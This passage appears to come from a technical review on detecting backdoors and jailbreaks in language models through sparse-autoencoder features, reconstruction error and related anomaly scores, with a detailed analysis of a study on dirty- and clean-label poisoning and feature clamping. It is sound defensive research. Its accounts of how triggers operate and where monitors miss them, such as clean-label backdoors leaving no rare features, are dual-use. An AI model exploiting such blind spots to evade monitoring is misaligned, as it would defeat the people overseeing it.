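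By contrast, two features that each have frequency 0.05 have $E = 250$, so if they never fire together, chance is not the explanation. A detector could ignore every pair whose expected count is too small, but the minimum has to be fairly high because each token contains so many pairs. At $E = 5$, a pair has a 0.7% chance of being absent by luck, so a token with 1,225 such pairs would produce about eight false novelties on average. At $E = 10$, the average falls to 0.06.

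If two features are equally frequent, reaching $E = 10$ with 100,000 reference tokens requires each to fire on at least 1% of tokens. The average feature in this dictionary fires on 50/65,536 of tokens, or about 0.08%. Two average features would need about 17 million reference tokens to reach $E = 10$, and probably more in practice, because tokens from the same document resemble each other and add less information than independent ones.

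Feature pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) found that SAEs distribute single concepts across many features. If two concepts have ten features each, the first prompt that combines them produces 100 new pairs at once. A harmless but unusual prompt, such as a request for a love scene in the style of a tax form, could therefore trigger many alarms.

### Ways to fill in the missing pairs

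Every remedy replaces the missing data with an assumption. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two features fire together with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used normalised pointwise mutual information, which divides pointwise mutual information by $-\log P(i,j)$ and has a maximum of 1. They counted features per document instead of per token, using an SAE with 65,536 features trained on Llama 3.3 70B. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common. To test this, they hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the planted combinations, while a language model asked to find correlations was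 unreliable.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is very noisy for rare features. If two features each appear in five of 5,000 documents and share one document, their normalised PMI is 0.62, just above the cutoff of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used in one test. Two unrelated features of this kind have about a 0.5% chance of sharing a document, so 10,000 such features would produce about 250,000 chance pairs. Requiring each feature to appear in a minimum number of documents removes these pairs, but it assumes that an attack will show up in features common enough to meet the minimum.

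Jiang and colleagues looked for pairs that occur together unusually often in a dataset. An anomaly detector should instead look for pairs that are active together now but had a strongly negative PMI in the reference set. If a pair never occurred in that set, its PMI is minus infinity whether the expected count $E$ was 0.1 or 250. The minimum should therefore apply to the expected count here, and the detector needs some smoothing.

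A second option is to keep the Mahalanobis distance but use the full covariance matrix of the codes. With one code per prompt and 1,000 reference prompts, the estimated matrix $S$ has no variance at all in at least 64,537 of its 65,536 directions, so it has no inverse. Shrinkage mixes it with its own diagonal:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\mathrm{diag}(S)$$

Shrinking the covariance matrix toward its diagonal assumes that correlations are weaker than they look. At $\lambda = 1$, the distance treats the features as independent. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. A code with one feature 2 above its mean and the other 2 below has a squared distance of 80, compared with 4.2 if both are 2 above. At $\lambda = 0.5$ these distances become 14.5 and 5.5, and at $\lambda = 1$ both are 8. Shrinkage therefore stabilizes the estimate but removes the signal that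 a combination is unusual, and small reference sets need the most shrinkage.

The local outlier factor avoids estimating pairs. It finds a code's nearest neighbours in the reference set and checks whether the code is much further from them than they are from their own neighbours. A value near 1 is normal. A rare but legitimate kind of prompt can pass if the reference set contains a few similar examples, so the method depends on the set containing some for every legitimate kind. It also depends on distances between codes reflecting how similar the prompts are. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, give some reason to think they do. They grouped 30,000 text snippets by how many active features the snippets shared, and the groups often made sense, including one largely about political conferences. Johnston and colleagues tried the local outlier factor on raw activations,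 where it slightly beat the Mahalanobis distance on average (0.85 against 0.82 on Mistral, 0.76 against 0.74 on Llama), but they did not run it on SAE codes.

The most ambitious remedy is to look at how features affect each other. In an attribution graph, the nodes are features and each edge is an estimate of how much one feature contributes to another. Two prompts could activate the same features but have different connections between them, and that difference is closer to what "a different mechanism" means than any list of feature pairs. The method assumes that the graph is accurate for each prompt and that ordinary prompts have similar graphs.

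So far there is little evidence that rare combinations of features can be told from ordinary variety. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026), a measure of how far an attack reroutes the paths in the attribution graph had a correlation of 0.46 with the attack's success, which accounts for about a fifth of the variance. The graph can also change drastically when a jailbreak fails. In one failed attack, where the clean prompt was about a cake and the attack was about a bomb, the graph lost 63% of its nodes and its remaining edges were five times as strong on average. Some of this change may come from the switch of subject.

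Johnston and colleagues ran a cruder version that estimates how much each attention head, a part of a layer that moves information between tokens, affects the model's answer. Across datasets and layers, this detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.60 with that of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, compared with 0.99 for the count of never-seen SAE features. The effects of heads therefore seem to carry information that a list of active features lacks. In some cases, the activation detector did no better than chance and the head-based one did modestly better, but combining the two kinds of data did not improve the average.

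### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have tested, on backdoored or jailbroken models, a score based only on which features fire together. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses SAEs on backdoors, but it calculates each feature's contribution to the output separately.

The closest evidence on triggers comes from Jiang and colleagues, who examined 10,000 training examples for Tulu 3, an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Features for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the responses, because many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to produce this phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes did so for coding problems too. This is a harmless accidental trigger, and co-occurrence counts helped to find it. But the researchers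 could count across thousands of training examples, whereas a monitor given one triggered prompt has only a single occurrence of a feature pair to work with.

The closest test for jailbreaks is in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026), which trained SAEs on safe inputs only and clustered the codes of about 206,000 safe examples. A new input's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that fire most often across all the safe data (at most 1–2% of the dictionary). The score rises if a feature that is common overall fires in a cluster where it is normally silent, so the method responds to unusual combinations. It also responds when features fire unusually strongly, and the published averages don't separate the two effects.

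The tests covered harmful requests, toxic language and eight kinds of jailbreak attack on six models. On the five larger models, the method's average AUROC was 0.904, hardly better than the 0.893 achieved using Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe inputs, the method detected between 26% and 68% of unsafe ones, depending on the model.

In one variant, Chen and colleagues gave each cluster its own list of frequent features, and the average AUROC fell to 0.790. One plausible reason is that each list leaves out features that are rare in its cluster, which are the ones that would reveal an odd combination. Another is that distances calculated from different features are hard to compare between clusters.

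Ordinary variety was a serious problem. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were absent from the reference data, everyday sentence completions and helpful chat conversations. The AUROC then ranged from 0.27 to 0.75, which is worse than chance on some models. Adjusting the score in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe inputs and 1% of the new harmless ones, raised the AUROC above 0.96 on every model. This worked because the two groups mostly fell into different clusters, but it required examples of both the attacks and the unfamiliar harmless text.

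### When the dictionary changes and the model does not

An SAE's features depend partly on its training, so the combinations they form do too. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A wider SAE might learn nine, one for each coloured shape. If blue triangles are rare, one would activate a rare pair of common features in the small SAE but a single rare feature in the wider one, even though the model's activation vector is the same.

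Sparsity encourages such composite features. If the directions for "blue" and "triangle" are perpendicular and have length 1, the L1 penalty for a blue triangle is $1 + 1 = 2$ when the SAE uses two features, but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ when it uses one feature pointing between them. Clarke, in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, found clusters of features that fire together in GPT-2 Small, and these were smaller and less common in wider SAEs. Feature splitting, in which one general feature breaks up into several more specific ones, also changes which pairs occur. In an example from GPT-2 Large in *MetaSAEs* (2026), one SAE has a single feature for the word "too", while another separates "too hot" from "me too". A pair that joined "too" with some other feature may then become two rarer pairs, each more likely to be missing from the reference set.

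Feature absorption happens when a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. An SAE might have a feature for days of the week and another for Monday. If the Monday feature's direction already includes the "day of the week" direction, the general feature doesn't need to fire on Mondays, which lowers the sparsity penalty. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduced this in small artificial settings where the true features were known. Absorption arose when features occurred together, and sometimes the general feature fired weakly instead of not firing at all.

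This complicates the search for missing partners. A "dangerous request" feature may be inactive on a prompt about explosives because the jailbreak suppressed it, or because an "explosives" feature absorbed it. Projecting the SAE's reconstruction onto the missing feature's direction might distinguish these cases. In the clean case above, a Monday feature pointing halfway between the two directions, with strength 1.41, still gives a projection of 1 onto "day of the week". If the model had dropped the concept, the projection would be near zero.

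One concept appearing without another would be most informative when the two almost always occur together, but that is also when an SAE is least likely to represent them as separate features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a limit on co-occurrence above which its training method no longer recovers the individual features.

A harmless adjective can disrupt the pairs. Bolik and colleagues compared the features active on a noun with and without adjectives, as in "yellow shovel" and "shovel". Adding an adjective typically removed 20–60% of the noun's original features, and further adjectives removed more. A TopK SAE has to drop a feature whenever it adds one, but the effect also appeared in SAEs without a fixed density. Absorption seems to be only part of the cause, because SAEs designed to reduce it behaved similarly.

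Pairs of features are lost more often than single features, because losing either member breaks the pair. If 20% of the features disappear, about 36% of the original pairs do too, and if 60% disappear, about 84% of the pairs do. Before treating a changed combination as suspicious, an operator would need to know how much harmless rewording changes the score. Rewriting the reference prompts in several ways and scoring each version would be an easy way to measure this.

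## When does reconstruction error rise, and has it exposed backdoors or jailbreaks?

A harmless adjective that replaces half of the active features may barely change the reconstruction error, so error could be a steadier signal than feature combinations. But error on ordinary text varies from token to token, and a trigger's contribution has to stand out against it.

### What an SAE misses on ordinary text

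Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary documents and tested how well a linear regression could predict the error from the activation. In most layers, the regression explained 70–95% of the variance in squared error, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. The error vector, which includes direction as well as size, was harder to predict, and the regression explained 15–72% of its variance, depending on the SAE.

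One explanation is that the SAE lacks some directions that the model uses all the time. If the dictionary contains nothing for a unit direction $\mathbf{u}$ that is perpendicular to the others in use, the error contains $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{u}$, a linear function of the activation $\mathbf{x}$. Directions in constant use are hard to fit into a sparse code because they take up a feature on every token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that features that fire very often have real functions, such as tracking a token's position, and seem to be intrinsic to the residual stream. Engels and colleagues suggest that future SAEs could handle such information in a small separate channel with no sparsity constraint.

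Shrinkage alone does not explain the predictable part of the error, though the Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations. Error caused only by shrinkage would have a cosine close to 1 with the activation, but the predictable part had a cosine of around 0.5.

Wider dictionaries reduce the predictable part and hardly affect the rest. For SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with a density of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained fraction of the variance as

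$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of features. This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for about a million. If the trend continues, even an infinitely wide dictionary would leave 18.6%. Adding the regression's prediction of the error to the reconstruction left roughly 12.2% unexplained at every width, so about two-thirds of that floor is not a linear function of the activation.

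It is unclear what this nonlinear part consists of. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer features that a bigger SAE would learn than the linear part does.

The same tokens tend to be hard for SAEs of every size to reconstruct. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. Switching to a larger SAE will therefore lower the baseline error, but will probably still produce false alarms on many of the same tokens. SAEs also reconstruct the early tokens of a text more easily, so Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of every document. Error scores therefore also need to be compared with scores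 from reference prompts of similar length.

### Why a dictionary that spans the space still leaves gaps

Reconstruction error rises because an SAE can use only a few features at once, with positive strengths, and has to choose them with a fixed encoder. Without these limits, the features could almost always represent a trigger's direction. An SAE with 65,536 features on a 4,096-dimensional residual stream has sixteen times as many directions as dimensions, so unless those directions are arranged very unevenly, some combination of them equals any given activation exactly.

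As a rough estimate, suppose that the SAE's 65,536 feature directions are random and that a trigger adds a component in another random direction. The best-aligned feature would have a cosine of about 0.07 with that component and could recover less than 0.5% of its squared length. The 50 best-aligned features together would recover about an eighth, but the SAE's 50 active features must also represent everything else about the token. Recovering the whole component would take thousands of features. Real dictionaries are not random, because training places their directions where ordinary activations vary. This improves reconstruction of unusual inputs that resemble ordinary ones, but probably worsens it in directions that are rarely active on ordinary text.

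The encoder also limits reconstruction, because it doesn't compare alternative codes. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions and replaced the encoder with a search for better codes of the same density. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left its nonlinear part almost unchanged, so on ordinary text most of the error seems to come from the dictionary and the sparsity rule.

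Error can also rise when no direction is missing. If every number in an activation doubles and the SAE explains the same fraction of it, the squared error quadruples. A detector can correct for this by dividing the error by the activation's squared length. However, Engels and colleagues found that length predicts the error much less well than the whole activation does, so much of the ordinary variation would probably remain after this correction. Error will also be large on tokens that carry more information than the allowed number of features can express.

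A trigger might even lower the error. If it makes the model prepare one fixed reply instead of processing a complicated prompt as usual, the activation could become simpler and easier to reconstruct. Flagging unusually small errors as well as large ones would cover this case but would also cause more false alarms.

### An illustrative detection problem

Suppose, as an invented example, that activations lie at a distance of 100 from their mean, so their squared distance is 10,000. An SAE that explains 80% of the variance then has an average squared error of 2,000. Suppose also that this error has a standard deviation of 400 across ordinary tokens.

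A trigger now adds a component that the SAE misses completely. The code stays the same, and the component is perpendicular to the existing error. By Pythagoras, a component of length 10 adds 100 to the squared error, or a quarter of a standard deviation, while one of length 40 adds 1,600, or four standard deviations.

A linear probe along the missing direction measures the component itself, whereas reconstruction error squares it and adds it to the errors in other directions. If ordinary activations have a standard deviation of 2 along that direction, the component of length 10 is five standard deviations from their mean. Assuming normal distributions of equal variance, reconstruction error would detect it with an AUROC of 0.57, while the probe's AUROC would exceed 0.999.

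The probe has an unfair advantage over the Mahalanobis distance, because only the probe requires knowing in advance which direction to measure. If the reference activations follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, their squared Mahalanobis distance has a standard deviation of about 90. The shorter component adds $(10/2)^2 = 25$ to the squared distance, and the longer one adds 400. The table gives each detector's response in standard deviations of its score on ordinary tokens.

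| Missing component | Reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Probe aimed at the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 10 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 5 |
| Length 40 | 4 | 4.4 | 20 |

Reconstruction error and Mahalanobis distance do almost equally badly on the shorter component, because both add up variation from thousands of directions when the trigger affects only one. Mahalanobis distance would do better if activations normally varied less along the missing direction, because it accounts for normal variation and reconstruction error does not. If ordinary activations had a standard deviation of 0.5 along that direction, the shorter component would raise the squared Mahalanobis distance by 4.4 standard deviations, but would still raise the reconstruction error by only 0.25.

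Since the error's size is so predictable on ordinary text, a detector could predict each token's squared error with a regression fitted on the reference set and score only the difference between the actual and predicted values. If the regression explains 90% of the variance, the standard deviation of the score falls from 400 to $400\sqrt{0.1} \approx 126$. The longer component then raises the score by 12.6 standard deviations and the shorter one by 0.8, which increases the AUROC for the shorter one from 0.57 to 0.71. This assumes that the trigger doesn't change the prediction. If the regression has learned that large values along this direction usually come with large errors, the prediction will rise too and cancel part of the signal.

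An ordinary autoencoder, with a narrow middle layer instead of sparse features, would also produce a reconstruction error when trained on the same activations, and it might be easier to train. The main reason to use an SAE is that one often exists already. Its features could also help someone investigate an alarm, although they don't describe the part of the activation that caused it.

### Large errors and consequential errors

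A short component can change a model's output if later layers respond strongly to its direction, and a long one can have no effect if they ignore it. To measure the effect of an error, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the next-token probabilities before and after. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

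where $p_t$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ is its probability after the replacement.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee used this method on GPT-2 Small and found that replacing a residual-stream activation with its reconstruction changed the output about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. The SAEs' errors seemed to fall in directions that were especially harmful to the model's output.

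Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, attributed much of this gap to the use of random directions as the comparison. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and random directions don't reflect this. They instead moved the activation along the difference between two unrelated activations, or between two artificial vectors with the same covariance as real ones. They didn't use the original activation in the difference because subtracting it has a large effect of its own. These movements changed the output about as much as SAE errors did on average, although the match varied between layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that the model is more sensitive to movements towards real activations than to those in random directions.

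SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful for their size, but they still matter more than random noise would. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to Gemma's reconstructions. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that part.

The error can also contain information about a specific prompt. *what is the functional role of sae errors* examines how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the correct form is "go", not "goes". Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs hurt performance on this task much more than removing those of SAEs on the outputs of individual layers. Replacing the errors with those from a prompt that needs the other verb form also pushed the model towards that form. The errors therefore seem to carry some of the information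 about whether the subject is singular or plural. A detector that records only the length of the error would lose this information, but a Mahalanobis distance computed on the error vectors could keep some of it.

A large reconstruction error doesn't always have a large effect on the model's output. Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output rather than the activation itself. These SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors that change the output very little. With ordinary SAEs, the output barely changed when the activation moved a short way along the error's direction. Beyond that, it changed roughly in proportion to the distance.

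A detector could use the KL divergence as its score. Suppose that a triggered model either complies with a request or refuses it, and that using the reconstruction lowers its chance of complying from 90% to 20%. The divergence is 1.15. On an ordinary prompt where that chance falls from 90% to 80%, the divergence is only 0.04. This score could detect a small component with a large effect on the output, which squared error would miss.

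However, it requires a second pass through the later layers, and it misses any attack that still works after the replacement. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* that such replacements make optimised jailbreaks succeed less often, so some attacks may depend on what the SAE leaves out.

A small reconstruction error doesn't prove that an activation is normal either, because a vector made entirely of dictionary directions can still be abnormal. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* describes artificial activations built from SAE features, some of which imitated the statistics and geometry of real codes. GPT-2 still responded to them differently than to real activations. A real activation is surrounded by a region in which small movements barely affect the output, and the artificial activations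 lacked this region.

### Tests on attacked models

Published tests on backdoored and jailbroken models mostly use feature counts, distances between codes or composite scores. Few, if any, report reconstruction error alone for both attacks and harmless prompts of similar length and topic. It is therefore largely unknown whether error by itself has exposed a backdoor or a jailbreak.

Johnston and colleagues could have computed reconstruction error, but both of their SAE scores use only the features. Error would have been worth testing, because it is the more natural signal to check when density is fixed. The test would have needed some care, because they applied SAEs trained on the original models to fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning can raise the error on every prompt, whether the model is using Alice's method or Bob's. The image detector of Karmacharya and colleagues doesn't use error in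 its score either.

The energy score includes reconstruction error. Suresh and colleagues report that their small GPT-2's SAE reconstructed Shakespeare and modern poetry less well than the simple stories it was trained on. Mean energy rose from 527.9 on the stories to 558.0 on the poetry and 600.4 on Shakespeare. As with the score on clean text, nearly all of this increase must come from the features, because error alone would have to average more than 70 times the median to produce the rise on Shakespeare. For jailbreaks, Suresh and colleagues report feature counts but no separate error.

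The SAEs that Chen and colleagues trained on safe inputs would suit a direct test, because they could not have learned directions that occur only in attacks. However, each SAE has 16,384 features and was trained on only about 13 activations per feature, so harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects might also produce large errors.

Backdoor research has focused on finding the features involved. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to another language after certain trigger words. It uses explained variance to check the quality of its SAEs, not to detect triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs the same triggered prompts through a clean model and its backdoored copy, then selects the features whose activations differ most.

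The same design would work well for reconstruction error, since neither prompt length nor topic could explain a difference between the two models. The test would also need prompts without the trigger, to separate the trigger's effect from that of fine-tuning. Suppose the clean model's squared error is 2,000 on both kinds of prompt, while the backdoored copy's is 2,300 with the trigger and 2,250 without it. The trigger then accounts for only 50 of the 300 increase.

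Jailbreaks usually work on the original model, so there is no clean copy to compare it with. A failed jailbreak of similar length, topic and style is probably the best control, since the main difference would be whether the model complied. Suresh and colleagues have already collected thousands of successful and failed attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, along with the activations needed to compute reconstruction error for each.

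## Which features respond when a backdoor is triggered?

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues ran the same prompts through clean and poisoned copies of a model, with and without the trigger, and used SAEs to see which features changed. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They poisoned each model by fine-tuning it on news stories (AG News), film reviews (SST-2) or safety-related instructions (LLM-LAT). The trigger was a rare token, an ordinary phrase or a particular style of sentence.

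### Separating the trigger from the poisoned weights

These backdoors make the model give a label of the attacker's choice, the target, instead of the correct one, the source. A logit is the raw score that a model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Let $g$ be the target's logit minus the source's, and let two subscripts stand for the model (clean $C$ or poisoned $P$) and the input (clean $C$ or triggered $T$). The backdoor's total effect then splits into three parts:

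$$g_{PT}-g_{CC} = \underbrace{(g_{CT}-g_{CC})}_{\text{trigger}} + \underbrace{(g_{PC}-g_{CC})}_{\text{weights}} + \underbrace{(g_{PT}-g_{PC}-g_{CT}+g_{CC})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In Gemma trained on AG News with false labels, the total shift for a phrase trigger was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5, the poisoned weights alone contributed almost nothing, and the interaction between the two contributed 18.2. The interaction made up 86.6% of the shift for the rare-token trigger and 89.1% for the style trigger.

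A working backdoor almost guarantees that the poisoned and clean models will differ mainly when the trigger is present, because the attacker wants the poisoned model to behave normally until then, and a clean model has no reason to react to the trigger. Comparing the two models is more informative about individual features. A trigger is often an odd piece of text, and some features may fire just because it is odd, but those should fire in the clean model too. A feature that fires only when the poisoned model reads the trigger reflects something that the fine-tuning changed.

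To find the features behind the shift, Zeng and colleagues multiply each feature's activation by how much its decoder direction favours the target label over the source label. They then keep the 60 features whose product changes most between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered inputs. This product measures only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. The paper doesn't name the layer, but the average densities of two of its Gemma SAEs, 63 and 109, match SAEs for layer 31 of 42 in Google's *gemma-scope-9b-it-res*, a public release for the instruction-tuned model. If the paper used those SAEs, about ten later layers could still change a feature's effect on the output.

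### Four kinds of response

Zeng and colleagues sort the 60 features by their average activation in the four conditions. With the paper's main settings, an interaction feature is more than twice as active when the poisoned model reads triggered inputs as in any other condition. A suppressed feature is nearly inactive when the poisoned model reads triggered inputs but active in the other three conditions. A weight-modified feature is, on average, more than twice as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger. The rule adds a small constant to each comparison so that tiny activations don't count, and it labels the remaining features mixed. The table gives one published example of each type.

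| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, trigger | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 4.34 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 5.47 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 3.22 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 0.73 |

A monitor usually has no clean copy of the model, so it can only compare the poisoned model with and without the trigger. The weight-modified feature barely changes between these conditions (9.5 to 9.8), so it is useful to an auditor with a clean copy but not to a monitor. The mixed feature nearly doubles in strength, but it is active in both conditions, so counting active features won't detect the change.

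The interaction feature is the best case for a rarity score, but even this feature fires on some clean inputs in the poisoned model, where its average activation on clean inputs is 0.4. A count of never-seen features would therefore ignore it if those inputs were the reference set. Suppose it fires at 14.1 on about 3% of clean inputs and is inactive on the rest. On a triggered input, it would then add about 34 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, if the detector treats features as independent, and about 50 to the energy score.

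The suppressed feature contributes more to the shift than any of the other three example features. Its direction presumably favours the source label, so its inactivity moves the model towards the target. The absence of an expected feature is therefore also a signal, though feature counts do not capture it. It can raise or lower the energy score, depending on the reference data. If the feature fires on 90% of the reference set, its weight in the score is $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, and a drop in its activation from 13 to 0 raises the energy by about 29. If the frequencies come from general text, where the feature might fire on 1% of tokens, the same drop lowers the energy by about 60.

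When a feature goes silent, the Mahalanobis distance rises clearly only if that feature is nearly always active on the reference set, which may not be true here. AG News has four categories, so a sports feature, for example, would be silent on most ordinary stories. Its silence is suspicious only if other features indicate that the story is about sports, so the detector would again need information about combinations of features.

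### False labels leave clearer traces

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify sports stories as business whenever a trigger is present. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some sports stories in the training data and labels them "business". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to business stories and leaves their labels alone, so a person who checks the data won't find wrong labels. Both methods usually worked, with the attack succeeding on more than 90% of triggered test inputs for AG News and SST-2.

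Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning seem to affect different features. Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label experiments, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label ones. In Gemma on AG News, 27–35 of the top 60 features were interaction features after dirty-label poisoning, depending on the trigger, compared with 10–16 after clean-label poisoning. There were 9–13 mixed features after dirty-label poisoning and 23–26 after clean-label poisoning. In other settings, the number of interaction features after dirty-label poisoning was as low as 22. The next table gives the shares across all models, datasets and triggers.

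| Type | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Mixed | 19.3% | 45.9% |
| Weight-modified | 8.3% | 12.3% |

The training data may explain this. When a story about football is labeled "business", nothing in its content predicts the label, so the model has to learn that the trigger overrides the content. This encourages a response to the trigger that is separate from normal processing. When the story is about business, the usual features already predict the label, and the easiest thing for the model to learn may be that the trigger is one more sign of business. At test time, the trigger would then strengthen features that ordinary business stories also activate.

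If so, rarity scores should detect dirty-label backdoors better than clean-label ones. After clean-label poisoning, most of the evidence would be how strongly common features activate and whether they appear alongside features for the wrong topic. If a clean-label backdoor gave a sports story the SAE features of a typical business story, the resulting code would contain no rare features. Zeng and colleagues did not test any anomaly score on single inputs, so this remains a prediction.

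"Mixed" is also a catch-all label for features that fail the other three tests. A feature that simply recognised the trigger's text would be inactive on clean inputs and equally active in both models on triggered ones. The rule would classify it as mixed, although normal processing may never use it and a rarity score would detect it easily.

The size of the contrast is uncertain because the categories depend on arbitrary thresholds. With a threshold ratio of 1.5 instead of 2, the mixed feature in the first table would count as an interaction feature. For Gemma, interaction features made up 49.1% of the dirty-label total and 18.1% of the clean-label total at the main settings, a gap of 31 percentage points. The gap was between 10 and 21 points at the 15 other settings in the paper. With four alternative Gemma SAEs, it was between 6 and 10 points.

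Some of these numbers also conflict with the published rule. Raising the small constant makes the test for interaction features stricter, so it should not increase their share. Yet in Gemma's dirty-label results, the share rises from 38.5% to 49.1% and then drops to 37.6% as the constant goes from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. In Llama's, it rises from 37.8% to 94.3% at a threshold ratio of 1.5. Dirty-label attacks have the larger share of interaction features in every comparison, so the direction of the difference is more believable than its size.

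The difference might explain why existing defences tend to work against only one kind of poisoning. On Llama, two defences called BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average success rate of dirty-label attacks to 17.3% and 15.6%, but left that of clean-label attacks at about 90%. RepGuard reduced clean-label success to 30.6% but left dirty-label success at 91.7%. However, the undefended success rates in this comparison are identical for all three models and don't match those given for Llama and Qwen elsewhere in the paper, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

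### Looking for the features without the trigger

The four-condition comparison requires the trigger, the target label and a clean model. For a defender who lacks the trigger and the target, Zeng and colleagues rank features by how far their average activation shifts between a small set of clean calibration inputs and the inputs that the defender wants to protect:

$$s_i = \frac{|\mu_i^{\text{sus}}-\mu_i^{\text{cal}}|}{\sigma_i^{\text{cal}}+\epsilon}$$

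Here $\mu_i^{\text{sus}}$ and $\mu_i^{\text{cal}}$ are feature $i$'s averages on the protected and calibration inputs, $\sigma_i^{\text{cal}}$ is its standard deviation on the calibration set, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Because the formula takes the absolute value, it picks up suppressed features as well as newly active ones.

This ranking compares two sets of inputs, so it can identify a suspicious feature but not a suspicious prompt. It also depends on what proportion of the protected inputs contain the trigger, which the paper does not state. For example, the interaction feature has a standard deviation of about 2.3 on clean inputs. Its average rises by about six standard deviations if every protected input contains the trigger, but by only 0.06 if one in a hundred does. With 1,000 protected inputs and 131,000 features, chance alone would move some feature's average by about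 0.14 standard deviations, assuming normal distributions. The ranking could therefore work well on a batch full of triggered prompts and fail on realistic traffic. A change of topic between the two sets would also raise harmless features in the ranking.

One could apply the same formula to a single prompt by replacing $\mu_i^{\text{sus}}$ with the prompt's activation. If the features are independent, the sum of the squared results would be roughly the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the method is related to a standard anomaly score.

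After choosing the suspicious features, Zeng and colleagues clamp them, replacing their activations with those of a trusted reference model on the same input. They add the original reconstruction error back so that only the chosen features change. Clamping is mainly a causal test of whether those features matter, but it also works as a defence. With the original pretrained model as the reference, attack success on AG News and SST-2 fell from above 90% to below 10% in all but two of 36 experiments, and the highest remaining success rate was 15.2%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about four percentage points of an unpoisoned model's.

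The results on LLM-LAT were weaker. Clean-label attacks on Gemma still succeeded 22–28% of the time, and a dirty-label style trigger on Llama succeeded 23.7% of the time. Much of this seems to come from using a pretrained model as the reference. When Zeng and colleagues used a clean fine-tuned model instead, Gemma's rare-token and phrase triggers succeeded less than 2% of the time, although the style trigger still succeeded 15.4% of the time. A pretrained model has not learned the fine-tuned model's safety behaviour, so its activations may be a poor guide to how the features should behave. But an operator who has a clean fine-tuned model could deploy it instead of the backdoored one.

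These figures are also the lowest attack success rates among the tested settings that did little harm to clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they couldn't choose the settings this way.

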